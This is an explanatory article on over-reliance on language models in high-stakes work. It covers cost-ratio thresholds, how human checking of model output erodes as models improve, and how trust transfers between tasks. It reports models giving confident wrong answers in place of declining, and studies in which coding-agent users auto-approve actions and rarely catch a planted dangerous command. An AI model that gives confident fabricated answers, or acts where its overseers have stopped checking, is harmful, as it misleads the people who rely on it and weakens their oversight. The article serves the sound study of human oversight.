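# Misplaced reliance on language models in high-stakes work, from birthday cards to nuclear reactors

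## What misplaced reliance is, and why the stakes change the standard

Misplaced reliance on a language model, or over-reliance, means using the model for a task it can't do reliably enough, or checking its output too little given how reliable it is on that task. Large language models (LLMs) are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most people get to know them on small jobs, where a mistake is briefly embarrassing. They may carry the habits they form there into medicine, law or engineering, where a mistake can injure someone. Research on the problem draws on older studies of pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, and on newer studies of why language models err.

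An LLM is a program that generates text piece by piece. Its developers first train it to predict the next word across a vast body of writing, which is called pretraining, and then train it further to behave as an assistant. Pretraining teaches spelling and grammar well because their patterns recur everywhere, but it teaches one-off facts badly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves for an idealised case that even error-free training text leaves a model with a minimum error rate on arbitrary facts, roughly equal to the share of those facts that occur only once in the text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three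 different dates, all wrong and all in the requested format. Readers take grammar, tone and layout as signs of competence, but these are the same whether or not the fact is true.

Later training removes many such errors, and error rates have fallen a good deal since the early models. But the tests developers use to compare models tend to reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two models on a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy score was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

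### Reliance, trust and how they go wrong

Relying on a language model means acting on its output. A lawyer who files a brief with citations an LLM supplied has relied on the model, whether or not he trusts it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Trust and reliance don't always go together. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, while an analyst with a deadline may doubt a summary and use it anyway. According to the model in *Trust Us*, stakes matter between attitude and intention, when a person weighs trust against perceived risk. Someone who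 trusts an LLM equally in two jobs can therefore sensibly rely on it only in the less risky one.

The terms for these failures come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who studied automation in general. They called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on the people left running it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for a day or more after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. Under-reliance on LLMs is also disuse, since it means rejecting output that would have given a better result.

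In the Microsoft research synthesis *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu favour judging reliance by how correct the output could be expected to be, rather than by how things turned out. They borrow an example in which a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who defers to the AI has chosen well, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. The converse matters more for safety. A nurse who copies an unchecked dose from a chatbot has relied on it badly, even if the dose happens to be right.

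Two mechanisms explain much of the misuse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over other evidence, including one's own judgement. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for evidence that would confirm it. The second mechanism is complacency. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions require that a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should, and that this lapse leads to a failure. Both experts and novices show complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats both mechanisms as problems of attention and reports that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

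*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* reports that automation bias and complacency both tend to increase under heavy workload and in high-consequence settings, where people often consciously decide to rely on imperfect automation. Serious work therefore does not necessarily make people more careful.

It is hard to say how common over-reliance on LLMs is. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) had three language models label which of 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents from 2015 to 2025 involved over-reliance, counting only those on which all three agreed. The number rose as AI spread, and over-reliance made up a sustained share of the total. However, incident reports show only what people noticed and chose to report, and this database covers all kinds of AI, not just LLMs. Ibrahim and colleagues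 acknowledge that direct evidence is thin and, plausibly, attribute this partly to the measuring tools. The classic experiment records whether a person who has given an answer switches after seeing the machine's. Someone using an LLM may instead accept its argument but reject its recommendation, or keep half a draft and rewrite the rest, over a dozen exchanges. Ibrahim and colleagues propose, among other things, planting errors in controlled studies and comparing how often people rely on an output with how often it is correct.

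### When to act on an output

How reliable is reliable enough depends on what an error costs. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1 unit, that acting on a wrong one costs α units, and that leaving the output unused gains and costs nothing. The number α is the cost ratio, the harm of acting on a wrong output divided by the benefit of acting on a right one. If the output has a probability p of being right, acting on it yields on average

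p − α(1 − p).

This is zero or better when p is at least α(1 − p), which rearranges to

p ≥ α / (1 + α).

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses this threshold to describe when a person would hand a question to an LLM. Kalai and colleagues reach the same formula for a test-taker, who should guess only when the chance of being right is high enough to justify risking the penalty for being wrong.

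Three examples show how much the standard changes with the stakes. The cost ratios are round numbers for illustration, and the last column gives the average result of acting on answers from a model that is right 99.5% of the time.

| Use | Cost ratio α | Required chance of being right | Tolerable errors | Average result at 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday card | 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 | +0.99 |
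| Client letter | 99 | 99% | 1 in 100 | +0.50 |
| Reactor action | 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | about 1 in 1,000,000 | about −5,000 |

A clumsy verse on a birthday card loses about as much goodwill as a good one earns, so a model that gets it right half the time is good enough. A letter that gives a client the wrong deadline can cost many times what the drafting saved, but a model that is right 99.5% of the time is still worth using for letters. If a reactor operator opens a valve on the model's advice, that same error rate is 5,000 times too high. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would halve the mistakes a letter-writer sees, but the reactor's operator would still face an error rate 5,000 times too high instead of 10,000.

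In the formula, p is the chance of being right on this task in these conditions, not an average over everything the model does. The payoffs are measured against what would happen otherwise, so high stakes do not by themselves make α large. In an emergency where doing nothing also causes harm, a right action gains more, so α falls, and refusing the model's help may be the more harmful mistake. Outperforming the user is not enough to justify relying on the model. If the user would be right 60% of the time and the model 90%, and α is 99, neither should act alone if waiting or asking someone else is possible.

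A model could apply the rule itself and decline when its confidence was too low. Kalai and colleagues tested this in the 2026 article with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked the models 4,326 factual questions, many of them obscure, and stated in each prompt how much credit the model would get for declining. The credits corresponded to cost ratios of 0, 1, 3 and 9. All four models declined more often as the stated stakes rose, but at ratios of 3 and 9 each scored worse than if it had declined every question. Newer models may do better, and ordinary office questions are easier than these. But a ratio of 9 is far below that of the client letter, and the result gives little reason to rely on the model to apply the threshold.

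### What the rule leaves out

The formula assumes that every wrong output causes the same known loss, and that this loss falls on the person who decides. Yet errors within a single task can differ widely in how much harm they do. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a lift's capacity sign, where an overestimate is worse than a small mistake in a student's revision notes. Four other complications affect almost any serious use.

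If a reviewer catches a share d of the errors before they do harm, and the review takes little effort, the effective cost ratio drops from α to α(1 − d). For the client letter, a reviewer who caught nine errors in ten would lower the required reliability from 99% to about 91%. Review can therefore make up for an unreliable model, provided that d is as high as the organisation thinks. Errors that nobody notices also distort the estimate of p, because the user counts them as successes. An aunt who gets a card with the wrong age on it will probably say so, but a wrong figure in a report that nobody rereads is never counted as an error.

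Whether anyone can undo the error matters as much. Deleting a bad draft takes a second, but once the letter has gone out the firm has to write to the client again, and some physical actions can't be undone. The cost ratio therefore jumps when an error becomes hard or impossible to reverse, so a check is most useful just before then.

The person who benefits from relying on a model often doesn't bear most of the harm when it is wrong. A solicitor who drafts with an LLM saves an hour, but the client bears most of the loss from a missed deadline. If only a third of the harm falls on the solicitor, her own cost ratio is 33 rather than 99, and she will accept 97%. Her calculation is correct for her own interests, but she relies on the model too much for the client's. An organisation therefore cannot leave the choice of α to the individual user.

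Repetition raises the chance of at least one error. At 99% reliability each letter just breaks even, but a firm that sends 100 of them has about a 63% chance of at least one error, if errors are independent. Under the same assumption, a reactor system that acted once a minute with an error rate of one in a million would have about a 41% chance of at least one error within a year. This hardly matters when losses are small, because gains and losses average out, but they do not average out when a single error can destroy the plant. Independence is also a generous assumption for an LLM, because many users of one model may encounter the same flaw on the same day.

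### One system for trivial and critical work

People over-relied on machines such as autopilots before LLMs existed. Operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. But a pilot's confidence in an autopilot at least comes from flying with it. A calculator does a narrow job so dependably that, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe, losing some speed at mental arithmetic is a modest loss.

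An LLM is different because people use the same system for both trivial and critical jobs. Vafa and colleagues point out that the same model can help a programmer write code and summarise a doctor's notes. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) describes a large team's work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to find out what general models could do for nuclear energy research. By the time someone has to decide whether to use a model for a critical job, they already have months of experience with it on trivial ones, much of it good. Lee and See call trust "functionally specific" when it distinguishes between a system's functions and modes. A chatbot makes that hard because users type every request into the same box and get every reply in the same assured prose. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of an "illusion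 of universal competence", and Vafa and colleagues found in a large survey that seeing a model answer one question can shift people's expectations about another.

People say they would not blindly carry their trust in a language model over to higher-stakes work. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), 17 of 25 participants were reluctant to trust ChatGPT with a medical diagnosis, though they thought it suitable for general information. The rule requires this distinction. But the sample was small and the questions were hypothetical. At the end of a shift, when the answer is already on the screen, people may not act as they said they would.

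Anyone who must approve a high-stakes use of a model needs to know whether people keep checking its output as it improves, and whether its success on one task is evidence that it will succeed on the next. The organisation first sorts uses by what an error can cause, and nuclear plants provide a worked example of this. It then sets a reliability target and works out how much testing would show that the model meets it. It designs human review that catches errors, and limits what the model can do where review may fail. It decides on deployment only after these steps, and keeps checking afterwards.

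## Track how checking declines as the model improves

Suppose an analyst asks a language model to summarise every contract she receives. In the first week, she compares each summary with the contract. After thirty good summaries, another comparison seems like a waste of fifteen minutes, so she skips it and hears of no problems. Each success lowers her estimate of the chance that a check will find an error. Once she skips checks, she also stops collecting the evidence that could raise it again.

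People who overrule a machine lack feedback too. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by De Véricourt and Gurkan, models someone who supervises a machine on high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. A doctor who rejects the machine's advice to perform a biopsy never sees what it would have shown, so the supervisor in the model may never find out whether the machine's decisions are better than their own. Long experience with a system does not reliably correct either over-reliance or under-reliance.

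### When a check is worth its cost

Checking less can be the right response to a better model. Let q be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, d the detection rate (the share of those errors that a check catches), L the loss from an error that gets through, and k the cost of one check. A check pays for itself only if

k < q × d × L.

Suppose checking a client letter costs £20 in staff time and catches 90% of errors, and a letter with a wrong deadline costs £2,000 to put right. If one letter in ten is wrong, each check prevents £180 of loss on average. If one in twenty is wrong, it prevents £90. Checking stops paying for itself when fewer than about one letter in 90 is wrong, and at that point a firm could reasonably stop reading every letter. If the same £20 check protected equipment worth £20 million, it would pay for itself until errors were rarer than one in 900,000, so few improvements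 in the model would justify dropping it.

L has to include the client's loss as well as the solicitor's, or checking will stop too early. The rule also leaves out the information that checks provide. Even when individual checks are no longer worth doing for the errors they might catch, an organisation needs to keep doing some of them to measure q and to notice if it rises after an update or a change in the work.

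### How a better model can let more errors through

If people check a share c of outputs, chosen at random, the share of all outputs that are wrong and get through is

q × (1 − c × d).

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs with a detection rate of 90%.

| Error rate | Outputs checked | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 72 | 28 |
| 5% | 80% | 36 | 14 |
| 5% | 49% | 22 | 28 |
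| 5% | 40% | 18 | 32 |
| 5% | None | 0 | 50 |

Suppose a model makes errors in 10% of its outputs, and people check 80% of the outputs and catch 90% of the errors in those they check. Errors then get through in 2.8% of outputs. If the model's error rate halves and people check as much as before, that figure falls to 1.4%. If they cut their checking to 40% of outputs, it rises to 3.2%. They would have to check about 49% of outputs to keep it at 2.8%.

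The team used to catch 72 errors in every 1,000 outputs and now catches 18. The model is only twice as good, but it seems four times as good because the team also checks half as many outputs. Anyone who judges the model by the number of errors caught will then want to cut checking further. The share of checks that find an error is a much better guide. It fell from 9% to 4.5%, in line with the true change.

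People may be checking enough even if more errors get through. Compared with continuing to check 80%, the cut saves 400 checks and lets through 18 more errors. For the client letters, it saves £8,000 in checking but loses £36,000 to errors. If an error cost only £200, the loss would be £3,600 and the cut would be sensible. The calculation assumes random checks, and someone who can tell which outputs look doubtful will catch more errors with the same number of checks.

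### Do people check less when the model is better?

An experiment with recruiters tested this fairly directly, though with conventional prediction algorithms, not LLMs. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, who each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Some got recommendations from an algorithm that was right about 85% of the time, others from one that was right about 75% of the time, and all were told how accurate their algorithm was. Recruiters with the better algorithm followed it more often and spent less time on each application. They also judged the applicants less accurately, on a measure that took the recruiters' confidence into account.

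The drop in effort is more convincing than the drop in accuracy. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published results that recruiters made the right decision 74.4% of the time with the better algorithm, 75.4% with the worse one and 72.3% with none. He doubts that the difference in accuracy between the two algorithms would replicate. He also points out that recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed the better algorithm, so overriding it lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points.

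That exposes a gap in the checking rule, which assumes that a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one. A reviewer who is worse at the task than the model will sometimes do this, so the rule needs to subtract that harm from the value of the check. More checking helps only if the reviewer can tell good output from bad.

### Usage data from a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides field data on a much larger scale, drawn from logs of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by editing files or running commands. At the time of the study, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced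 users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops work.

People may auto-approve more often because they have watched an agent succeed hundreds of times and stopped looking at what it is about to do. If so, the extra interruptions are a by-product of auto-approval. People who let the agent run have to stop it once they see trouble, which they rarely needed to do when they approved every step, and they may miss trouble that isn't visible.

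Anthropic prefers to interpret the change as better supervision. In its view, experienced users stop approving each step, watch the work as a whole and step in when it matters. Some of its other figures fit this view. Among the company's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the agent failed less, people had less reason to step in, but Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

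The logs can't settle the matter because they don't show how many errors got through or whether users interrupted at the right moments. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate is therefore only a rough measure of how often users catch mistakes. According to the study, experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more steering. The study followed only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February was a very heavy user and may have differed from the others from the start.

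*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, gives some support to the supervision reading. The agent took about twelve actions per instruction from an expert and five per instruction from a novice, and experts' sessions ended in verified success about twice as often. So people can delegate more and still get better results. But expertise here means command of the subject, not long use of the tool, and Claude rated it using signs that included what the user asked to have verified. People who check well would therefore count as experts partly because they check well.

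Two months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave evidence that these approvals had been a poor check. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, although they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a plainly dangerous command placed among routine ones. The article promotes a product change, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Still, if d is near 14%, users who stop approving each action lose little protection, and the rise in auto-approval is less alarming than it seems. Newer users, who approved everything by hand, would also have been less safe than their checking rate suggested.

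Code is relatively easy to check, since a programmer can run it and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine or finance, verifying the output may take considerable effort, which could slow the growth of trust. That effort could equally mean that once people trust the model, they notice fewer of the errors that would lead them to trust it less.

### The scaling paradox

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a better AI can make a person and an AI perform worse together. In the model, a worker has a fixed number of hours, C, and a supply of similar projects, each of which goes through three steps.

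1. The worker sets it up, which takes t₀ hours.
2. The AI attempts it and succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−gs). Here s is the AI's scale, a logarithmic measure of its size and computing power, and g is how well scale turns into success on this kind of work.
3. The worker reviews the result for t hours, without knowing beforehand whether it is faulty. If it is, the review fixes it with probability 1 − exp(−t), so one hour repairs about 63% of faulty results and two hours about 86%.

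A project fails only if both the AI and the review fail, so the expected number of successes is

C × (1 − exp(−gs − t)) / (t₀ + t).

A longer review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer of them. The worker chooses t to get the most successes. She knows s, because she knows which version she is using, but she has to guess g.

If she guesses correctly, a better AI either helps or does no harm. She shortens her reviews by the right amount and takes on more projects. If she guesses too high (over-perception), she shortens them too much. The table applies the formula to illustrative numbers: 1,000 working hours, four hours to set up each project, and a worker who estimates g at its true value, twice that value, or half of it.

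| AI succeeds alone | Successes, correct guess | Successes, guess twice too high | Successes, guess half the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| 30% | 153 | 150 | 153 |
| 50% | 163 | 145 | 161 |
| 55% | 167 | 139 | 164 |
| 80% | 200 | 200 | 186 |

When the AI is right half the time, the worker who overestimates it believes it is right three times in four. She reviews each result for 17 minutes when she should spend 67. She completes 234 projects when 195 would be best, but only 62% of them succeed instead of 84%. When the AI improves to 55%, she almost stops reviewing, and her number of successful projects drops below the 144 she would have managed without AI. Each improvement raises the AI's own success rate a little, but because she overestimates it, she cuts her reviewing by more than the improvement can make up for. The losses end only when the AI is good enough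 to need no review, at 80% in this example. Qi and Wang prove that the decline occurs whenever the overestimate exceeds a threshold that depends on the set-up time.

Underestimating the AI never reverses the gains from its improvement. A worker who underestimates it also cuts her reviews as it improves, but by less than she safely could. Her projects succeed more often than they need to, and she loses only the time she could have spent on other projects.

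Qi and Wang argue that repeated use often won't correct a bad guess about how well a model performs, because performance varies so much from task to task and new models arrive before people have learned the old ones. They cite a 2025 trial by the research group METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time.

The paradox is a theorem about a simplified worker, and nobody has measured it in this form in a workplace. The simplification that matters most for high-stakes work is that a failed project earns nothing but does no damage. The person in the example fails on 24 projects when working alone and on 110 with the 55% AI and the inflated guess. Even with the 80% AI and a correct guess, she fails on 50, about twice as many as when working alone, because she takes on so many more projects. That may be an acceptable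 trade for a writer of advertising copy. But if each failure is a wrong drug dose, maximising successes is the wrong goal, and a better model can do more harm even when everyone judges its ability correctly.

Paying reviewers to check carefully becomes more expensive as errors become rarer. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Under the checking rule, a reviewer who earns a bonus only for errors she catches needs a bonus above k/(q × d) to make checking worthwhile, where k is the cost of a check, q is the error rate and d is the share of errors she detects. If a check costs £20 and she detects 90% of errors, the bonus must exceed about £220 when one output in ten is wrong, and about £22,000 when one in 1,000 is. It is also harder to stay alert for rare errors.

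### When colleagues stop checking

People also pick up their habits from each other. Biswas (2026) explores this in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* by simulating 400 users. In each round, a user does a task alone, accepts an AI's answer unchecked, or checks it. Users learn whether an answer is right only by checking it. Unchecked use gives them a weaker, overly optimistic signal, much like the one the analyst gets from the summaries she doesn't check.

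When users could learn from each other's results, their opinions converged, but average over-reliance did not rise. The over-reliance score rose from about 0.30 to 0.51 when users could also see their neighbours accepting answers unchecked and this made the option more attractive to them. The score weights unchecked use by how wrong the answer was. Making checks visible reversed the effect, as did weakening the influence of the neighbours' unchecked use.

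The rise follows partly from the simulation's assumption that people copy what they see, and Biswas offers the simulation as a way to isolate mechanisms, not as a forecast. The assumption is plausible in an office, where colleagues see the finished report and how quickly it appeared, but not whether anyone checked it.

Some people are willing to skip checks almost at once. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps researchers write systematic literature reviews and requires them to approve its work at set points. After a short trial, 22 of 63 participants said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. They might act differently if their own names were on the review, but a compulsory approval step does little if about a third of users see no need to read what they approve.

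### Evidence from outside software

Outside programming the evidence is thinner, and little of it follows the same people over time. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports an experiment that followed participants through three rounds of questions about videos. They could watch the relevant passage, ask an AI assistant, or do both. Between the first round and the third, the share who asked the AI without watching rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones. Participants whose assistant gave deceptive answers went back to check the video more often than those with a helpful one, but still only about 16% did so for short videos and 14% for long ones.

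Medicine has field data on checking because many clinics now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports editing figures for 960 such notes. Physicians signed 14.9% of them without changing a word, and in the median note they changed 9% of the words. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Differences in specialty and in the drafts explain some of that spread, but it is wide enough that a hospital's average would be a poor guide to how any one doctor works. The figures don't track change over time, so they can't show whether the doctors who edited least had once edited more. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* cites earlier work at other clinics, where clinicians frequently edited the drafts and the amount of editing varied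 widely between sections of the note.

People may check a model's draft carefully and still change little of it. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), a small study of reports on patients with chronic disease, found that three physicians changed only an estimated 8.3% of the text across 24 cases. Their review time did not fall, because they remained responsible for the content and verified all of it. Their edits alone would do little to distinguish them from doctors who barely read the drafts.

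Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compares everyday chatbot conversations in which Claude produced a finished item, such as a document, with those in which it did not. When Claude produced a finished item, users gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. The differences are small, and Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* cautions that the data are correlational. People may also check a finished document after they leave the chat, which the logs would not record.

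### What to log

Four measures, recorded from the first day of use, give an organisation most of what it needs to tell whether its checking is declining.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Checking rate | Share of outputs that someone compared with a source or tested | A click on "approve" looks like a check |
| Time per check | Minutes spent, relative to the length and difficulty of the output | An open window may have nobody in front of it |
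| Overrides | Share of checked outputs that the reviewer rejected or changed in substance | It falls when the model improves and also when reviewers stop looking |
| Errors found later | Errors discovered after acceptance, and whether anyone had checked that output | It misses every error that nobody notices |

Records of what people do are better evidence of checking than what they say they do, though both are useful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of how people verify a model's answers, recorded whether participants clicked the links provided or ran their own searches, as well as what they said they had done. One way of displaying the model's uncertainty made people less likely to click the links than in the baseline condition. A change in how answers are displayed can therefore reduce checking even when the model stays the same.

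Override rates and time per check are most useful when tracked together. If reviewers override the model less often but spend as long on each check, the model has probably improved, but if they also spend less time, they may have stopped reading. For example, the log will record an approval when a doctor signs a two-page note after eight seconds, even though the doctor has not read it.

The fourth measure requires an audit, because errors in unchecked work tend to stay hidden. Each month, the organisation can draw a random sample of accepted outputs, including ones that nobody checked, and have someone competent go through them thoroughly. If a careful audit of 200 unchecked letters finds six with errors, the model's error rate on that work is about 3%, give or take a couple of points. The organisation can use that figure in the checking rule instead of anyone's impression. It can also show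 the figure to staff, which is the simplest form of what Qi and Wang call perception alignment, or correcting people's beliefs about what the AI can do.

Each entry should record the kind of task, the model version and the default settings, because a change in settings can change the measured checking rate. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic made automatic review of actions the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. A company that tracked only manual approvals would have seen its checking rate fall sharply that month, even if its programmers were reading the code as carefully as before.

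## Ask whether success on one task says anything about another

A firm can use a log of checked client letters to measure how often a model gets client letters right. Eventually someone at the firm will want the same model to calculate filing deadlines, and colleagues who have seen its letters will already have a view on whether it can. Trust transfer is a change in trust on one task caused by seeing the system perform another. In experiments, trust carries over mostly to tasks that people see as similar or easier. This only partly supports the common story that trust climbs from trivial tasks to critical ones as each success persuades people to try something with more at stake. The model's ability may also not carry over to the new task, even when people's trust does.

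### Trust spreads to similar and easier tasks

In the clearest experiment, *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2019), 32 people saw a household robot that picked up objects and moved around a room, and a simulated self-driving car that parked and handled junctions. For each machine, participants sorted twelve tasks by category and difficulty. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it with three of the tasks, watched it succeed twice or fail twice at other tasks, and then rated the three again.

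People trusted similar tasks to a similar degree. After the household demonstrations, their trust in another task of the same category differed from their trust in the demonstrated task by only 0.28 points on average. The difference was 1.78 points for a task in the other category, although trust in those tasks had also shifted a little.

Trust also carried over differently depending on the difficulty of the task. Among people who saw the car succeed, trust in an easier task differed from trust in the demonstrated one by 1.25 points, and trust in a harder task differed by 2.43. Someone who had watched the car handle a busy roundabout would tend to trust it on an empty one, but not the other way round. Soh and colleagues report the same pattern for the household robot, though their text appears to swap its two averages. Distrust after a failure seemed to spread more to harder tasks, but that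 result was not statistically significant.

Contrary to the common story, seeing a model write birthday verses should do little to make people trust it to diagnose a rare disease. But a task can be critical without looking hard. Copying a patient's doses from a chart to a discharge form takes a nurse a few minutes and no special insight, yet a mistake can kill the patient. The risk is therefore greatest when a model has done something people find hard and the critical job looks routine. Hospital staff who have seen a model explain a rare disease to a specialist's satisfaction may not think to test whether it copies doses correctly.

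That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, which did not vary the stakes. The robots' failures were harmless, each person saw only two demonstrations, and the comparison of easier and harder tasks included about 15 people per machine.

### Carry-over within one chatbot

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people's beliefs about an AI assistant carry over from one task to another. Its 240 participants worked on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures in random order, with ten rounds of each. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

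People carried some of their confidence in the assistant from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a belief 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. At that rate, someone who finished a task thinking the assistant was right 90% of the time would start the next one 18 to 24 points more confident than someone who finished at 30%. Participants then corrected their beliefs at roughly half the rate the evidence justified, and those beliefs largely determined whether they let the assistant answer.

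Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as rational, which is right for their experiment because success on one task carried no information about the next. In ordinary use, some carry-over is reasonable because a model that is better at one task is often better at many others. How much a success should count depends on how much more likely it is from a model that can do the new job than from one that can't.

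Suppose a pharmacist thinks a model is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable at calculating doses. If 95% of reliable models and 90% of unreliable ones would write a good patient letter, a good letter should raise her confidence that the model is reliable from 50% to only 51%. If 95% of reliable models and 20% of unreliable ones would pass a set of test calculations, a pass should raise her confidence from 50% to 83%. Another hundred good letters would add little, because a model that can write the first can probably write the rest.

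### When a more capable model does worse in use

Vafa and colleagues studied how people infer from a model's answer to one question whether it will get another right. They use the term human generalization function for the rule behind these inferences. In their survey, respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed LLM would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

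For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their mind. The researchers used early responses to find pairs that were more likely to change beliefs, so the data set contains far more belief changes than a random sample would. The scarcity of changes among random pairs is evidence against the idea that any success makes people trust a model with everything. It is compatible with the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found, because one answer is much weaker evidence than ten rounds with feedback.

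People's inferences about what a model can do can make the better of two models worse in use. For example, model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. B is at least as good as A on every question. Users of A soon learn to ask it only about arithmetic, while users of B see it handle multivariable calculus and wrongly assume that it can do single-variable calculus too.

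With 100 questions of each kind, A's users get 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while B's users get 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, A's net value is 100 and B's is 200 − 100α, so B is better when α is below 1. For the client letter, where α is 99, B's net value is −9,700. Users who knew about the gap would get a net value of 200 from B at any α, so the loss comes entirely from the mistaken inference of users who didn't.

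Vafa and colleagues then tested whether real models behave like B. They scored eight LLMs on how well people's beliefs matched what each model could do. People earned credit for confidence in an answer the model got right, and α times as much for doubt about an answer it got wrong. The score is the share of the available credit they earned. The table shows four of the eight models and expresses each cost ratio as the chance of being right that it requires.

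| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

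The evidence for that reversal is weak. At the 99% threshold, almost all the credit is for doubting wrong answers, so the score is close to the average doubt people had about them. That average was roughly 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, a tiny difference for an estimate based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. GPT-4 still led at the 90% threshold. Under a second scoring method in the paper's appendix, GPT-4 also led at 95% and fell to last place only at 99%.

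The score also leaves out how many errors each model makes. Suppose GPT-4 gets 20 questions in 100 wrong and Alpaca gets 60 wrong, and people act on answers in proportion to their confidence. They would act on about 12 of GPT-4's errors and 37 of Alpaca's, so GPT-4 would do much less harm despite its lower score.

The researchers also did not measure these beliefs directly, but predicted them with BERT, a small language model they had trained on the survey. BERT received each pair of questions and whether the LLM had got the first one right. A more accurate LLM gets more first questions right, which raises the predicted confidence in its other answers, including the wrong ones. Some of the false confidence is therefore built into the method. Real users also see many answers before they rely on a model for serious work, and may learn something different from them.

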